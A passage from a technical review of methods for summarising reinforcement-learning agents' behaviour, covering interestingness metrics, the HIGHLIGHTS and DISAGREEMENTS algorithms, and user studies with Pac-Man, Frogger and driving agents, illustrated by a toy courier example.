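A state is labelled a local high or low only if its value is at least as high, or at least as low, as that of every state recorded as following it. If the values stay fixed, recording more transitions can therefore remove a label but never add one. A state with only one recorded successor always gets a label, because one of the two conditions must hold. Rarely visited states are thus more likely to be labelled, whether or not anything notable happens there. The Frogger log included a lot of exploration, which may be why only 11 of the optimised agent's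 348 states were labelled.

The value assigned to the end of a run also matters. Suppose the courier received -1 for reaching the goal instead of +20. It would still take the same route, because every extra step loses a point, but the state values would range from -5 at the Dock to -1 at the Gate, all below the value of 0 at the end of a run. The Gate would no longer be a maximum, and the Bridge would become a minimum because even a fall would lead to a higher value. The definition compares only state values, so it ignores the penalty for falling, which is part of the reward for the step.

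Sequeira and Gervasio point out that if an agent gives all states high values, minima and maxima can't be told apart. The same problem arises whenever the values are alike, even if they are low. After the courier's first straight run to the goal with a learning rate of 0.5, the Gate has a value of 10 and every other state still has a value of 0. The Dock, the Corridor and the Fork each lead to a state of equal value, so each is both a minimum and a maximum. Requiring strictly higher or lower values would remove these labels but wouldn't reveal anything about the agent. Where values are nearly equal, small errors in the estimates can determine the labels, because the definitions don't require a difference of any particular size.

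Agents that use camera images have a further problem, because if no state ever recurs, each has a single successor and every state is a minimum or a maximum. For such agents, Sequeira and Gervasio suggested looking for situations where different actions all lead to higher values or all lead to lower ones. This requires a way to find out what the untried actions would do. The *IxDRL* toolkit instead scores how high the value is and how fast it is changing.

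### Unusually high and low values

*Value outliers* are unusually high or low compared with the agent's values as a whole, rather than with those of neighbouring states. The Frogger paper's appendix flags an action in a state if

|Q(s,a) − mean of all action values| > λ × standard deviation

with λ = 2 for Frogger. The optimised, high-vision and fear-water agents had eight, nine and two value outliers respectively. The courier's 15 action values have a mean of 14.7 and a standard deviation of 9.4. The only outlier is stepping sideways on the Bridge, which lies 3.7 standard deviations below the mean. The rule finds the fall because it uses action values. Applied to the five state values, which run evenly from 16 to 20, it finds nothing.

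The appendix also describes *variance outliers*, which are meant to find risky states that can lead to either much better or much worse ones. The method takes the absolute difference between V(s) and the value of each possible next state, then computes the variance of these differences. Taken literally, this misses some risky states. If an action can raise the value by 5 or lower it by 5, both differences are 5 and their variance is zero.

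*IxDRL*'s *Value* metric rescales the state values so that the lowest across all the agent's runs becomes -1 and the highest becomes 1. The courier's states score -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 along the route. Sequeira and Gervasio interpret a high score as being near the goal and a low one as being far from it. This works for the courier, whose only positive reward comes at the end, but less well when rewards arrive along the way. In Breakout, average Value was lowest in the group of runs where few bricks remained and the agent lost its last lives. But with few bricks left, there is also little reward left to earn, so the value could be low even if the agent were about to clear the wall.

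The rescaling also makes agents hard to compare, because each agent's scale depends on its own highest and lowest values. An agent's average Value therefore shows where in its own range it spends its time. The Hopper agent averaged above 0.5, while the Breakout and StarCraft agents averaged below 0. Sequeira and Gervasio link the Hopper agent's high average to its good performance, but a perfect courier would average 0, because it visits each of its five states once per run.

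### Goal Conduciveness

*Goal Conduciveness* measures how fast the value is rising or falling during a run:

Goal Conduciveness = sin(arctan(ρ × slope)) = ρ × slope / √(1 + (ρ × slope)²)

The slope is the change in value per step, after the value is rescaled to between 0 and 1. The constant ρ, which is 100 in the toolkit, makes small slopes easier to see. A value that rose steadily through its whole range over 160 steps, the average length of a StarCraft run, would score 0.53. The courier's value covers its range in four steps, so the courier scores almost exactly 1 whenever it moves steadily forward.

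Sequeira and Gervasio consider falling values especially interesting, and say that large changes may point to unexpected outside events. They estimate the slope from three time steps with a standard formula:

slope = (3V(t) − 4V(t−1) + V(t−2)) / 2

The formula works well for smooth curves but can give a misleading score when progress suddenly stops. Suppose the courier moves from the Fork to the Bridge and then waits. Its last three rescaled values are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, so the slope is -0.125 and Goal Conduciveness is about -1. The courier therefore appears to be moving rapidly away from its goal, although its value hasn't fallen. If it waits again, the score returns to 0.

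Goal Conduciveness can also fail to distinguish success from failure. If the end of a run is assigned a value of 0, the metric drops to about -1 both when the courier falls and when it reaches the goal, because a state's value includes only future rewards. Incongruity avoids this problem because it also counts the reward just received.

In *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) sorted 1,000 StarCraft runs into seven groups by the similarity of their interestingness scores. They report that Goal Conduciveness clearly separated the groups by whether the agent achieved its main or secondary objectives. It was highest, at 0.19, for runs in which the agent won Banshees and used them to destroy the enemy's main building. But it did not rank the groups by success. Three groups in which the agent captured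 secondary objectives and then wandered about averaged between 0.00 and 0.02, while a group of mostly failed attacks averaged 0.07. Long periods of wandering pull the average towards zero. Some separation was also to be expected, because Goal Conduciveness was one of the scores used to form the groups.

Sequeira and colleagues then trained models to predict each metric from 529 features of the current situation, such as the health of each force. Most of the models were accurate, but those for Goal Conduciveness and Incongruity were not. The researchers attribute this to the two metrics' dependence on several time steps. So a still image of a flagged moment may not show a person why the value was changing.

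### Low values and stalled progress

Research on robots suggests that a low value alone is a poor sign of trouble. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built a system that takes over from a robot arm when its training run stops making progress. They found a rule based on low values unreliable because normal work includes brief low-value moments, such as when the arm adjusts its grip. Their system instead adds up how far recent gains in value fall short of an expected gain per step, giving more weight to recent steps and to shortfalls far from the end of the task. A courier that kept waiting on the Bridge would accumulate a shortfall even if its value stayed high.

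Deng and colleagues tested the system without this trend measure on two tasks, picking up an aubergine and inserting a memory module. The success rate fell from 95% to 85%, and the share of steps that needed human intervention rose from 11.1% to 16.9%. In two successful runs that they examined closely, the system stepped in exactly when the value reached a local minimum. But a successful rescue makes the value rise afterwards, which tends to turn the moment of intervention into a minimum, so these runs are weak evidence that minima mark the right moments to intervene.

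*IxDRL* distinguishes the level of the value from its trend, and *AgentPRM* (2025) makes a loosely similar distinction for language-model agents. It scores an agent's steps by "promise", the chance of eventual success, and "progress", which accounts for how successive steps depend on each other.

### The courier's states under each metric

The table compares the courier's 100 exploratory runs with 100 runs after training.

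| Metric | Exploratory runs | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Most visits | Dock | all tie |
| Fewest visits | Gate | all tie |
| Strategic state among Dock, Corridor and Fork | Fork | Fork |
| Highest evenness of actions | Fork | Fork, if it breaks ties at random |
| Lowest evenness of actions | Gate | all except the Fork tie |
| Highest state importance | Bridge | Bridge |
| Largest gap between best and second-best action | all except the Fork tie | all except the Fork tie |
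| Highest average loss from actions taken | Bridge | none |
| Lowest Incongruity | Bridge, during a fall | none |
| Value outlier | Bridge, stepping sideways | Bridge, stepping sideways |
| Local maximum | Gate | Gate |
| Local minimum | Dock, Fork | Dock, Corridor, Fork, Bridge |
| Highest Value | Gate | Gate |
| Lowest Value | Dock | Dock |
| Lowest Goal Conduciveness | wherever it stops or turns back | none |

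The metrics compare different things. Visit counts and evenness depend on what the courier did, while state importance depends on what it could lose. Local extremes depend on the order of the states along the route and on which moves the log contains. Several metrics may select the same state for unrelated reasons. For example, the Gate has the fewest visits because some runs end before reaching it, and the highest value because the goal is one step away.

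## Turning scores into clips, sequences and profiles

An interestingness metric picks out single steps, and as Amir and Amir point out, watching a self-driving car for one second reveals very little. A method for explaining an agent also has to specify how much to show around each step, how many moments to include and what to do when the highest-scoring moments all look alike. These choices can make two summaries based on the same metric very different.

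### HIGHLIGHTS step by step

HIGHLIGHTS builds its summary while the agent plays. It has five settings, shown here with the values from Amir and Amir's Pac-Man experiments.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Clips in the summary | 5 |
| Steps in each clip | 40 |
| Simulated runs | 50 |
| Gap between one flagged state and the next | 50 steps |
| Steps shown after the flagged state | 10 |

The program keeps a buffer of the latest 40 steps and a priority queue of up to five clips. A priority queue is a list that keeps its entries in order of score, so the program can always find the lowest one quickly. At every step of a run, the program does the following:

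1. It lets the agent act and adds the state and action to the buffer, deleting the oldest entry if the buffer is full.
2. It calculates the state's importance, the highest minus the lowest action value.
3. It flags the state if the gap since the last flagged state has passed and either the queue has a free place or the state scores higher than the lowest entry. If the queue is full, the new entry replaces the lowest one.
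4. Ten steps after flagging a state, it saves the contents of the buffer as that state's clip.

A clip shows 29 steps before the flagged state, the state itself and 10 steps after it. With a gap of 50, at least 10 unseen steps separate two clips from the same run.

Suppose the trained courier's summary can hold two clips of three steps each, with one step after the flagged state and a gap of three. The courier always passes through the same five states, which have importance scores of 1, 2, 1, 39 and 2.

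| Run | What the program does | Flagged states afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flags the Dock and the Bridge because the queue has free places | Dock (1), Bridge (39) |
| 2 | Replaces the Dock with the Corridor, then skips the Bridge because of the gap | Corridor (2), Bridge (39) |
| 3 | Replaces the Corridor with the Bridge | Bridge (39), Bridge (39) |

Later runs don't change the summary, because none of their states scores above 39. The finished summary shows the courier going from the Fork over the Bridge to the Gate twice.

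In the second run, a state with a score of 2 kept out one with a score of 39. This can happen because the program flags the first state that beats the lowest entry, even if a much higher-scoring one soon follows. When ghosts close in on Pac-Man over several steps, the flagged state may come well before the most dangerous moment. The next ten steps may still show that moment, but the clip keeps the flagged state's lower score, which makes it easier to displace later. Amir and Amir say the algorithm could easily work offline, on a finished log. An offline version could avoid this problem by finding the peaks before choosing clips.

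The published pseudo-code also doesn't clear the buffer between runs. If it were implemented exactly as written and Pac-Man died five steps after a flagged state, the clip would end with the first five steps of a new game.

### Three remedies for near-duplicates

The courier's two clips are identical because HIGHLIGHTS scores each state without comparing it with those already in the summary. The same can happen in any task where the most important situations resemble each other. In Pac-Man, for example, many of them involve a ghost right next to the player, so five clips could all show nearly the same escape.

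Amir and Amir address this with a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares a new state's importance only with that of the most similar state already in the summary. If the new state scores higher, its clip replaces the similar state's clip. This requires a measure of similarity, such as the straight-line distance between two lists of features.

Suppose the distance between two of the courier's states is the number of steps between them. The first two runs go as before, leaving the Corridor and the Bridge in the summary. In the third run, the program compares the new visit to the Bridge with the one already in the summary, finds a tie and changes nothing. The two clips now cover the whole route, because the Corridor stays in the summary despite its score of 2. In Amir and Amir's second experiment, this kind of variety helped viewers with the hardest of three comparisons between agents.

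The rule doesn't guarantee variety, because it considers only the nearest state. If two flagged states are at positions 0 and 10 on a scale, a more important state at 4 would replace the one at 0, and an even more important one at 6 would then replace the one at 4. The two flagged states would now be 4 apart instead of 10, and more replacements could bring them closer.

Sequeira and Gervasio instead compare whole sets of clips. When a metric flags a new moment and the summary already has its full number of clips, k, there are k + 1 candidates. The program keeps the k candidates with the highest value of

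(largest distance between any two clips) × (smallest distance between any two clips)

where distances range from 0 to 1. The largest distance rewards a wide spread, and the smallest penalises near-duplicates. For example, suppose the summary has room for three clips and the four candidates lie at 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on a scale.

| Candidates kept | Largest distance | Smallest distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
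| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 0, 0.1, 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The program would drop the candidate at 0.1. The result depends heavily on what the distance measures. For Frogger, Sequeira and Gervasio used the difference in game score because they wanted clips from different stages of the game. By this measure, a moment on the road and a moment on the river are identical if the score is the same, and the same manoeuvre repeated at a different score counts as variety.

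Huang and colleagues removed duplicates from their driving summaries by clustering. They ran each policy for 10,000 steps and kept the most critical 10% of states. They sorted these 1,000 states into ten groups with k-means++, which assigns each state to the nearest of ten central points. The summary showed the most critical state from each group.

They measured similarity using the output of the neural network's last hidden layer, which is a compressed representation of the situation. This avoids designing a distance measure by hand, but it can hide a fault in the policy. If a driving policy had never learned to distinguish a pedestrian from a lamp post, states containing either might be grouped together, and the summary would show only one of them.

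The three methods also differ in how much importance they give up for variety. Huang and colleagues look for variety only among the most critical states. This would add no variety for the trained courier, because a fifth of its steps are on the Bridge and the top 10% would all be Bridge steps. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would keep the Corridor, which adds variety but shows a moment of little consequence. Sequeira and Gervasio's product ignores how extreme a flagged state's score is, so it suits metrics that only label states, such as local maxima, better than metrics that rank them.

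Another approach scores whole summaries instead of individual states. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) describes a method that trains a group of neural networks on all the agent's recorded runs to estimate its action values. For each candidate summary, the method trains another group on only the runs in that summary, then uses held-out runs to score how well this group recovers the agent's values. Summaries with near-duplicate clips should score poorly because the second clip gives the networks little new to learn from. But training networks for every candidate takes a lot of compute, and there are about 75 million ways to choose five runs from 100.

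None of these methods shows how common a situation is. Amir and Amir found that participants sometimes justified their choice of agent by referring to a single event in a clip. They recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so that they don't give such events too much or too little weight. Viewers also need to know which moment in a clip matters. Sequeira and Gervasio noticed that people sometimes couldn't tell which part of a Frogger clip to look at, so they made each clip fade in and out around the flagged moment.

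Other researchers have added information to the clips. Saulières describes work that combines HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most influence the agent's choice. Another project combines HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with reward decomposition, which splits the expected reward by source, such as food and ghosts in Pac-Man.

### Sequences from a minimum to a maximum

Short clips don't show how an agent gets from one important situation to another. Sequeira and Gervasio therefore also made summaries that each show one continuous sequence, from a local minimum of the value function to a local maximum. They meant these sequences to show how the agent overcomes a difficulty and reaches a goal it has learned. In the Frogger study, sequences could last up to 80 steps, about as long as four ordinary 21-step clips. Viewers were more confident in their answers after watching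 a sequence than after any other kind of summary.

To find likely sequences, the program builds a graph of the agent's history. Each state is a point, and each recorded transition is an arrow labeled with its estimated probability, P̂(s′|s,a). The program then uses a variant of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to look for the most likely path from a starting state to each possible target.

The accepted manuscript of the Frogger paper gives the probability of a path as the sum of the probabilities of its steps. It should be their product:

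P(path) = P̂(s₁|s₀,a₀) × P̂(s₂|s₁,a₁) × … × P̂(sₙ|sₙ₋₁,aₙ₋₁)

Suppose that one path has two steps with a probability of 0.9 each, and another has four steps with a probability of 0.5 each.

| Path | Sum | Product | Length, using −ln P̂ per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps at 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Four steps at 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 2.77 |

Both sums are above 1, so they can't be probabilities, and they rank the less likely path first. The last column shows how to use the product in a shortest-path search. Dijkstra's algorithm adds step lengths, so if each step has length −ln P̂, the total is −ln of the product and the shortest path is the most likely one. The sum may therefore be a mistake in the written formula that doesn't affect the program.

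The method also weights paths by value. With likelihood alone, the search would tend to favour short, safe paths to minor goals. One simple way to weight them would be to multiply each path's probability by the value of its final state. A path with a 60% chance of reaching a state worth 20 would then score 12, while a path certain to reach a state worth 10 would score 10.

The probabilities on the arrows assume that the agent takes the actions along the path. They don't measure how likely it is to choose those actions. In the courier's world, every action has a fixed result, so every recorded path has a probability of 1, including one that starts by turning back from the Corridor. To find the paths the courier is likely to take, each step's probability has to be multiplied by the probability of the chosen action. In the exploratory log, the direct route from the Dock to the Gate via the left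 side of the Fork then has a probability of

120/180 × 100/160 × 50/120 × 95/120 ≈ 0.14

In Frogger, the difference matters more for the search than for viewers, because Sequeira and Gervasio took the footage from games the trained agents played.

Sequeira and Gervasio found 28 likely sequences for the optimised Frogger agent, 8 for the high-vision agent and 6 for the fear-water agent. They interpret the high number as a sign that the optimised agent understood the task better. But for the optimised and fear-water agents, the number of sequences may simply reflect how many minima and maxima could serve as start and end points. The optimised agent had four minima and seven maxima, which make 28 pairs, and the fear-water agent had two minima and three maxima, which make 6.

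A sequence is also only as meaningful as the states at its ends. The fear-water agent's maxima were not real goals, so its sequences show only how it reached places it had learned to prefer. The trained courier's sequence from the Dock to the Gate would show almost the whole route, but the courier isn't overcoming any difficulty at the Dock.

### Profiles for designers

Designers who want to improve an agent can spend more time on it than the typical viewer of a summary, and can work with numbers as well as videos. Sequeira and Gervasio built the *IxDRL* toolkit for designers who are experts in reinforcement learning. Its viewer can sort recorded runs by their average score on any metric and show each video with graphs of the scores. The project did not include a user study, so there is no evidence yet about whether the toolkit helps designers find faults they would miss by watching ordinary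 recordings.

The toolkit averages each metric over all steps of all runs to produce a *profile* of the agent. Sequeira and Gervasio profiled their three agents from 1,000 runs each. The Hopper agent performed well and consistently. The Breakout agent was erratic, with an average reward of 110 and a standard deviation of 143, and the StarCraft agent destroyed the enemy's main building in 36% of its runs. The StarCraft agent's average Confidence was about 0, and the other two agents scored lower. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute this to the fact that giving the right order matters more in a strategy game than most individual movements do in Breakout or Hopper.

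This comparison is weak evidence of which agent is more competent, because the agents had different tasks and learned with different algorithms. Hopper's Confidence also comes from a different formula, the one for continuous actions. Profiles would be easier to interpret for two agents trained on the same task, or for one agent before and after retraining.

An average can also hide a pattern within each run. The Hopper agent rarely fails, but its average Confidence was -0.8, which looks alarming. The graphs for individual joints show its Confidence in controlling the foot peaking at about 0.3 before each jump and dropping in mid-air. A designer who saw only the profile might try to correct a weakness the agent doesn't have.

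### Groups of similar runs

*IxDRL* can also calculate a profile for each run and group runs with similar profiles. It starts with every run in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, measuring the distance between two groups by their most dissimilar pair of runs, one from each group. Sequeira and Gervasio applied this to the Breakout agent, counting the loss of a life as the end of a run.

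| Runs in group | Average lives | Average reward | Average steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 451 | 3.5 | 12 | 248 | The agent makes little progress early in the game |
| 226 | 3.7 | 318 | 2,879 | The agent destroys many bricks early in the game |
| 70 | 1.0 | 359 | 740 | The ball gets above the wall and destroys it from there |
| 190 | 0.3 | 29 | 332 | The agent loses its last lives with few bricks left |
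| 63 | 2.0 | 37 | 166 | The agent misses a ball on the right with few bricks left |

A designer could start with a few videos from each group instead of watching 1,000, and might then train the agent more on positions with few bricks left.

Sequeira and Gervasio emphasise that the program found these groups without using the game score or the number of lives. But the match with the stages of the game is less surprising than it sounds, because the groups differed mainly in Value and Stochasticity, and Value estimates future reward, which depends on how many bricks are left. Within the group of 70, all runs also have exactly the same reward and length, and the same is true within the group of 63, so any reasonable method would put these near-copies together.

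The number of groups was also partly a choice. The Silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of how well separated groups are, favoured 14, but Sequeira and Gervasio chose five because this gave a better balance between the number of groups and their sizes. So the table doesn't show that the agent has five kinds of behaviour.

Averaging over a run also removes the order of events, so a run in which the agent starts confident and ends uncertain can have the same profile as one in which the opposite happens. Sequeira and Gervasio had to use averages because the Breakout runs varied so much in length. For runs of similar length, they suggest dynamic time warping, which compares two series of scores after stretching or compressing them in time so that similar parts line up.

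### Tracing scores back to the task

The remaining analysis looks for features of the task that are associated with high or low scores. For StarCraft, Sequeira and Gervasio applied SHAP to the models that predict each metric from 529 features of the situation. SHAP assigns each feature a contribution, and the contributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction. For example, if a model predicts a Confidence of -0.2 at some moment and the average is 0.6, the contributions add up to -0.8.

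Over roughly 300,000 steps that the models had not seen in training, the features that most influenced Value were the distance to the enemy's main building, the health of both forces and whether the agent was attacking that building. Value rose as the agent got closer to the building during an attack, and it was higher when the agent's force was healthy and the enemy's was weak. A designer would expect these results, which is mildly reassuring. An unexpected feature among the most influential would be a reason to investigate.

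The toolkit also applies SHAP to single moments. It finds steps with unusually high or low scores for a metric and lists the features that contributed most to each score. For example, when the StarCraft agent's Confidence in using its Banshees suddenly dropped, the listed features matched what the video showed. Sequeira and Gervasio plan to group unusual moments by their SHAP values, so that the toolkit can find recurring causes without someone watching every video.

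"Causes" may be too strong a word, because SHAP explains the model that predicts the score, and the agent receives the battlefield as map layers rather than as the 529 features. A feature can therefore seem influential only because it changes along with something the agent does respond to. If the courier's battery ran down steadily on the way to the goal, a model could learn to predict high state values from a low battery, even though charging the battery would not move the courier further from the goal. To find out whether a feature affects the score, a designer would have to change only that feature in the simulator and recalculate the score.

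## Value-difference summaries tested on people

In most experiments on summaries of important states, participants watch clips of two agents and choose the one they would rather have play for them. The researchers know each agent's average score, so they can mark each choice right or wrong. The studies in this section recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, online marketplaces for small paid tasks.

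Viewers learn something from any clip of an agent, so a fair test compares the important clips with others. The usual baseline is the same number of clips, of the same length, taken from random moments in the agent's play. If people do better with the important clips than with the random ones, the selection of moments is the likely reason.

### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. After passing a required quiz on the rules, participants compared the agents in pairs. For each pair, they watched summaries made with the same method and earned 10 cents for a correct choice. The clips hid the score, so participants had to judge the play itself.

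In the first experiment, 40 people compared the agents using HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips and clips from the start of each agent's play. The clips from the start show what a viewer would see by watching from the beginning until time ran out. The second experiment had 48 new participants and replaced these clips with ones chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the variant that avoids near-duplicates. Each participant in both experiments made nine choices, one for each pair of agents with each method.

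| Experiment | Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | 12.09 |
| 1 | HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 2.38 |
| 2 | HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 3.06 |
| 2 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 5.15 |

The odds of a correct choice are the number of correct choices divided by the number of wrong ones, and an odds ratio divides the odds under one method by the odds under another. For example, if 60% of choices were correct with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean that 78% were correct with HIGHLIGHTS, and a ratio of 5.15 would mean about 89%. The odds ratios are safer to rely on than the p-values, because Amir and Amir give p = 0.001 for the 2.38 result, but its test statistic (χ² = 6.93) corresponds to about 0.008.

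In the first experiment, the advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir suggest that the agents trained for 200 and 400 games were too similar to tell apart with any summary, while those trained for 200 and 2,000 games differed so much that random clips were enough. In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better than random clips for all three pairs.

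HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped most with the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. Its odds ratio against plain HIGHLIGHTS was 4.2 for this pair, with no significant difference for the other two pairs. Participants often explained their choice by citing a clip in which ghosts caught the weaker agent or one in which the stronger agent ate ghosts. A single event could therefore determine their choice, and in this case it led them to the right agent.

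The odds ratio of 12.09 is so high partly because the first clips were poor. They were particularly misleading for what should have been the easiest pair, because the best agent seemed to take more risks early in the game. One participant predicted that its risky turns would end its game first. Someone who judges an agent by watching it from the start could make the same mistake.

These experiments used one game and three agents that differed only in how long they had trained. Choosing the better player is an easy test, because a viewer can pass it by noticing which one eats more ghosts, without being able to predict what either agent will do next. The results may also depend on a few videos. Different participants could see different random summaries, but the paper mentions no such variation for HIGHLIGHTS. For the hardest pair, people using HIGHLIGHTS did worse in the second experiment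 than in the first, which shows how much results can vary with samples of this size.

### Working out what an agent wants

The 2018 agents based their decisions on seven hand-made features of the game. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the summaries also work for agents whose neural networks learn from screen pixels. It used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV but scored states by the gap between the best and second-best action values.

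This study used three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. The regular agent earned reward for points, the power-pill agent earned it only for eating the pills that make ghosts edible, and the fear-ghosts agent received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Participants chose the better agent in each pair, as in the earlier study. For each agent, they also selected up to three objects they considered most important to its strategy and described the strategy in their own words.

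The study divided 133 participants into four groups. Two groups watched important clips and two watched random ones. One group in each pair also saw a saliency map that highlighted the most influential parts of the screen in green. Because a single set of random clips could be unusually good or bad by chance, the researchers made ten sets and assigned them to participants at random.

| | Random clips | Important clips | Random clips with saliency maps | Important clips with saliency maps |
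|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices of the better agent | 54% | 70% | 65% | 71% |
| Score for selecting the right objects | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0.73 | 2.55 |

For the group shown random clips without saliency maps, the 95% confidence interval for correct choices ran from 45% to 64%. That range includes the 50% expected from guessing, so these people may have learned nothing that helped them choose. Without saliency maps, important clips led to significantly more correct choices than random clips (p = 0.014). With saliency maps, the difference was smaller and not significant.

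The results were clearer for selecting objects, where important clips led to higher scores both without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). People who watched these clips were more likely to identify goals such as power pills and edible ghosts. This is better evidence of understanding than the choice between agents, because a viewer can tell which agent plays better without knowing what either is trying to do.

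The scoring still required some judgement, because two of the researchers decided before the study which objects were correct for each agent. For the power-pill agent, participants gained a point for selecting power pills or Pac-Man and lost one for anything else. This answer key relies heavily on what the researchers rewarded, and an agent may not use the objects it earns rewards for in the way a person would. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a way to check the answers against such an agent's true reasoning.

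Saliency maps did not significantly improve any of these results. They came closest to significance when added to random clips in the choice between agents (p = 0.062) and to important clips in the written descriptions of strategy (p = 0.088). Fewer than a third of participants' justifications mentioned the maps' green overlay, and some participants found it hard to follow in a moving video.

Some people in pilot studies also misread the maps. An agent whose attention spread over many parts of the screen had not yet learned which information was important, but they thought it was good because it seemed to be considering more information. Participants with advanced experience in AI seemed to choose better with the maps than without them, but there were only 17 of them in that part of the study.

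The results also matter for research on explanations of single decisions, because anyone testing such an explanation has to choose which decisions to show. In this study, that choice made more difference than adding the explanations.

### Knowing when to take over

Huang and colleagues tested whether seeing the states that a policy treats as critical helps people decide when to intervene while supervising a self-driving car. Supervisors have to make this decision repeatedly, whereas choosing an agent is a single decision.

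The first study used made-up sets of critical states for Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. A state is critical when the ball is about to reach the policy's paddle. One set was correct, and the other four each contained one mistake: a missing state, a superfluous state, a milder version of a superfluous state, or a wrong action. Each of the 72 participants either saw one of these sets or, in the control group, read only that the policy wins 95% of its games.

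People who saw a wrong action trusted the policy less, were less willing to use it and were more likely to think it needed help than people who saw the correct set (p < 0.0001 for each). Missing and superfluous states did not significantly change these ratings. There was weak evidence that they made people slightly more likely to say they would take control in the critical situations (p = 0.11).

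People reacted little even to superfluous states, which were visible on the screen. Huang and colleagues suggest that because Pong is so simple, people assumed the policy could handle situations they hadn't seen. With about 12 people per group, the study could also have missed moderate effects. If people also react weakly to missing states in more serious tasks, that is a problem for the method, because a policy that doesn't recognise a dangerous situation most needs supervision.

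Almost half of the people who saw the correct examples still said they would take control in a critical situation, although they had just watched the policy act correctly in a similar one.

The second study used Huang and colleagues' two driving policies, the better of which had trained for longer. It divided 60 participants into three groups. One group saw ten critical states for each policy, another saw ten random states, and the third saw a one-minute recording. Everyone judged both policies. Participants rated how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic situations, seven of which were critical.

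People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference. People who had seen the critical states also tended to report more trust in the better policy, but this difference was not significant. A general question about trust may be too vague to detect a difference that matters only in certain situations.

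Seeing the critical states also made people less likely to take control overall, even from the worse policy. That is desirable when the policy can handle the situation, but the worse policy was known to fail in two of the seven critical test situations. The published analysis combines all seven, so it doesn't show whether people intervened at the right moments. Nobody drove or supervised a moving car, and people may act differently when they have only a second to decide.

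### When two good agents have the same highlights

The two driving policies crashed at similar rates, and it is hard to use summaries to choose between agents that perform almost equally well. *I Don't Think So* points out that two good agents may treat the same states as important and take the same, correct actions there. Their HIGHLIGHTS summaries would then look alike, even if the agents behaved differently elsewhere. If the summaries showed different situations, viewers wouldn't know what the other agent would have done in each.

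For example, suppose only one of two couriers has learned to take a shortcut from the Dock to the Fork. Both go straight over the Bridge, their most important state. A short clip of the crossing would look the same for both and wouldn't show the shortcut.

The paper's solution, an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS, runs one agent and checks at every step what the other would do. When their choices differ, the algorithm lets the second agent take over for a few steps and records the result. It then returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the first agent. Afterwards, the agents swap roles, because the agent being run determines which situations come up.

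This can produce far too many disagreements to show. The program therefore ranks them by how far apart the agents end up:

importance = |V(s₁) − V(s₂)|

Here s₁ and s₂ are the states the two agents reach a fixed number of steps after disagreeing. V(s) is the sum of both agents' values for state s, with each agent's values rescaled so that its lowest action value is 0 and its highest is 1.

Two steps after leaving the Dock, the courier that took the shortcut is on the Bridge and the other is at the Fork. The courier's action values range from -20 to 20, so rescaling them to between 0 and 1 changes the Bridge's value from 19 to 0.975 and the Fork's from 18 to 0.95. If both couriers agree on these values, the importance is 2 × 0.975 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.05. If they had disagreed only about going left or right at the Fork, the importance would be 0, because both routes lead to the Bridge. Comparing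 where the agents end up filters out disagreements that have no lasting effect, such as whether to overtake a car on the left or the right.

The researchers tested the algorithm on three Frogger agents with average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. They showed 74 participants either HIGHLIGHTS or DISAGREEMENTS summaries of each pair and asked which agent was better. Participants who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries were significantly better at identifying the stronger agent in every pair (p < 0.0001 for both pairs that included the best agent, p = 0.018 for the two weaker agents).

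Participants' comments suggest that many people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips rejected the best agent because it looked indecisive, not because the summaries looked the same, as the objection predicts. The researchers trace this impression to a single clip of the frog leaping between logs. As in the Pac-Man study, one event strongly influenced people's judgement, but this time it misled them. Showing both agents in the same situation may guard against this, because viewers can see whether the other agent handles it any better.

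DISAGREEMENTS also had the advantage of showing participants each agent in more situations. Participants in that group watched two videos of each pair, both showing both agents, while those in the HIGHLIGHTS group watched one video of each agent. No group watched random clips of both agents side by side, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from the side-by-side format alone.

In a second study, 45 people watched agents drive on a motorway and judged which of two agents showed a trait more strongly, such as keeping its distance from other cars. For one of the two pairs of agents, people did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS (p = 0.014). The researchers attribute most of that difference to bad luck, because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent showed it only in the bottom lane. On a question about the other pair, people did somewhat worse with DISAGREEMENTS,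 though not significantly. In some of the DISAGREEMENTS clips, one agent had no cars ahead, so it could drive fast and looked less considerate than it was. Each summary had only five clips, so such coincidences can change the result.

The algorithm also requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and it can't reveal a fault that both agents share. If neither courier has learned to stop for pedestrians, they don't disagree about it. DISAGREEMENTS is therefore better suited to choosing between agents than to deciding whether either is good enough to use.

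### Judging an update to an agent

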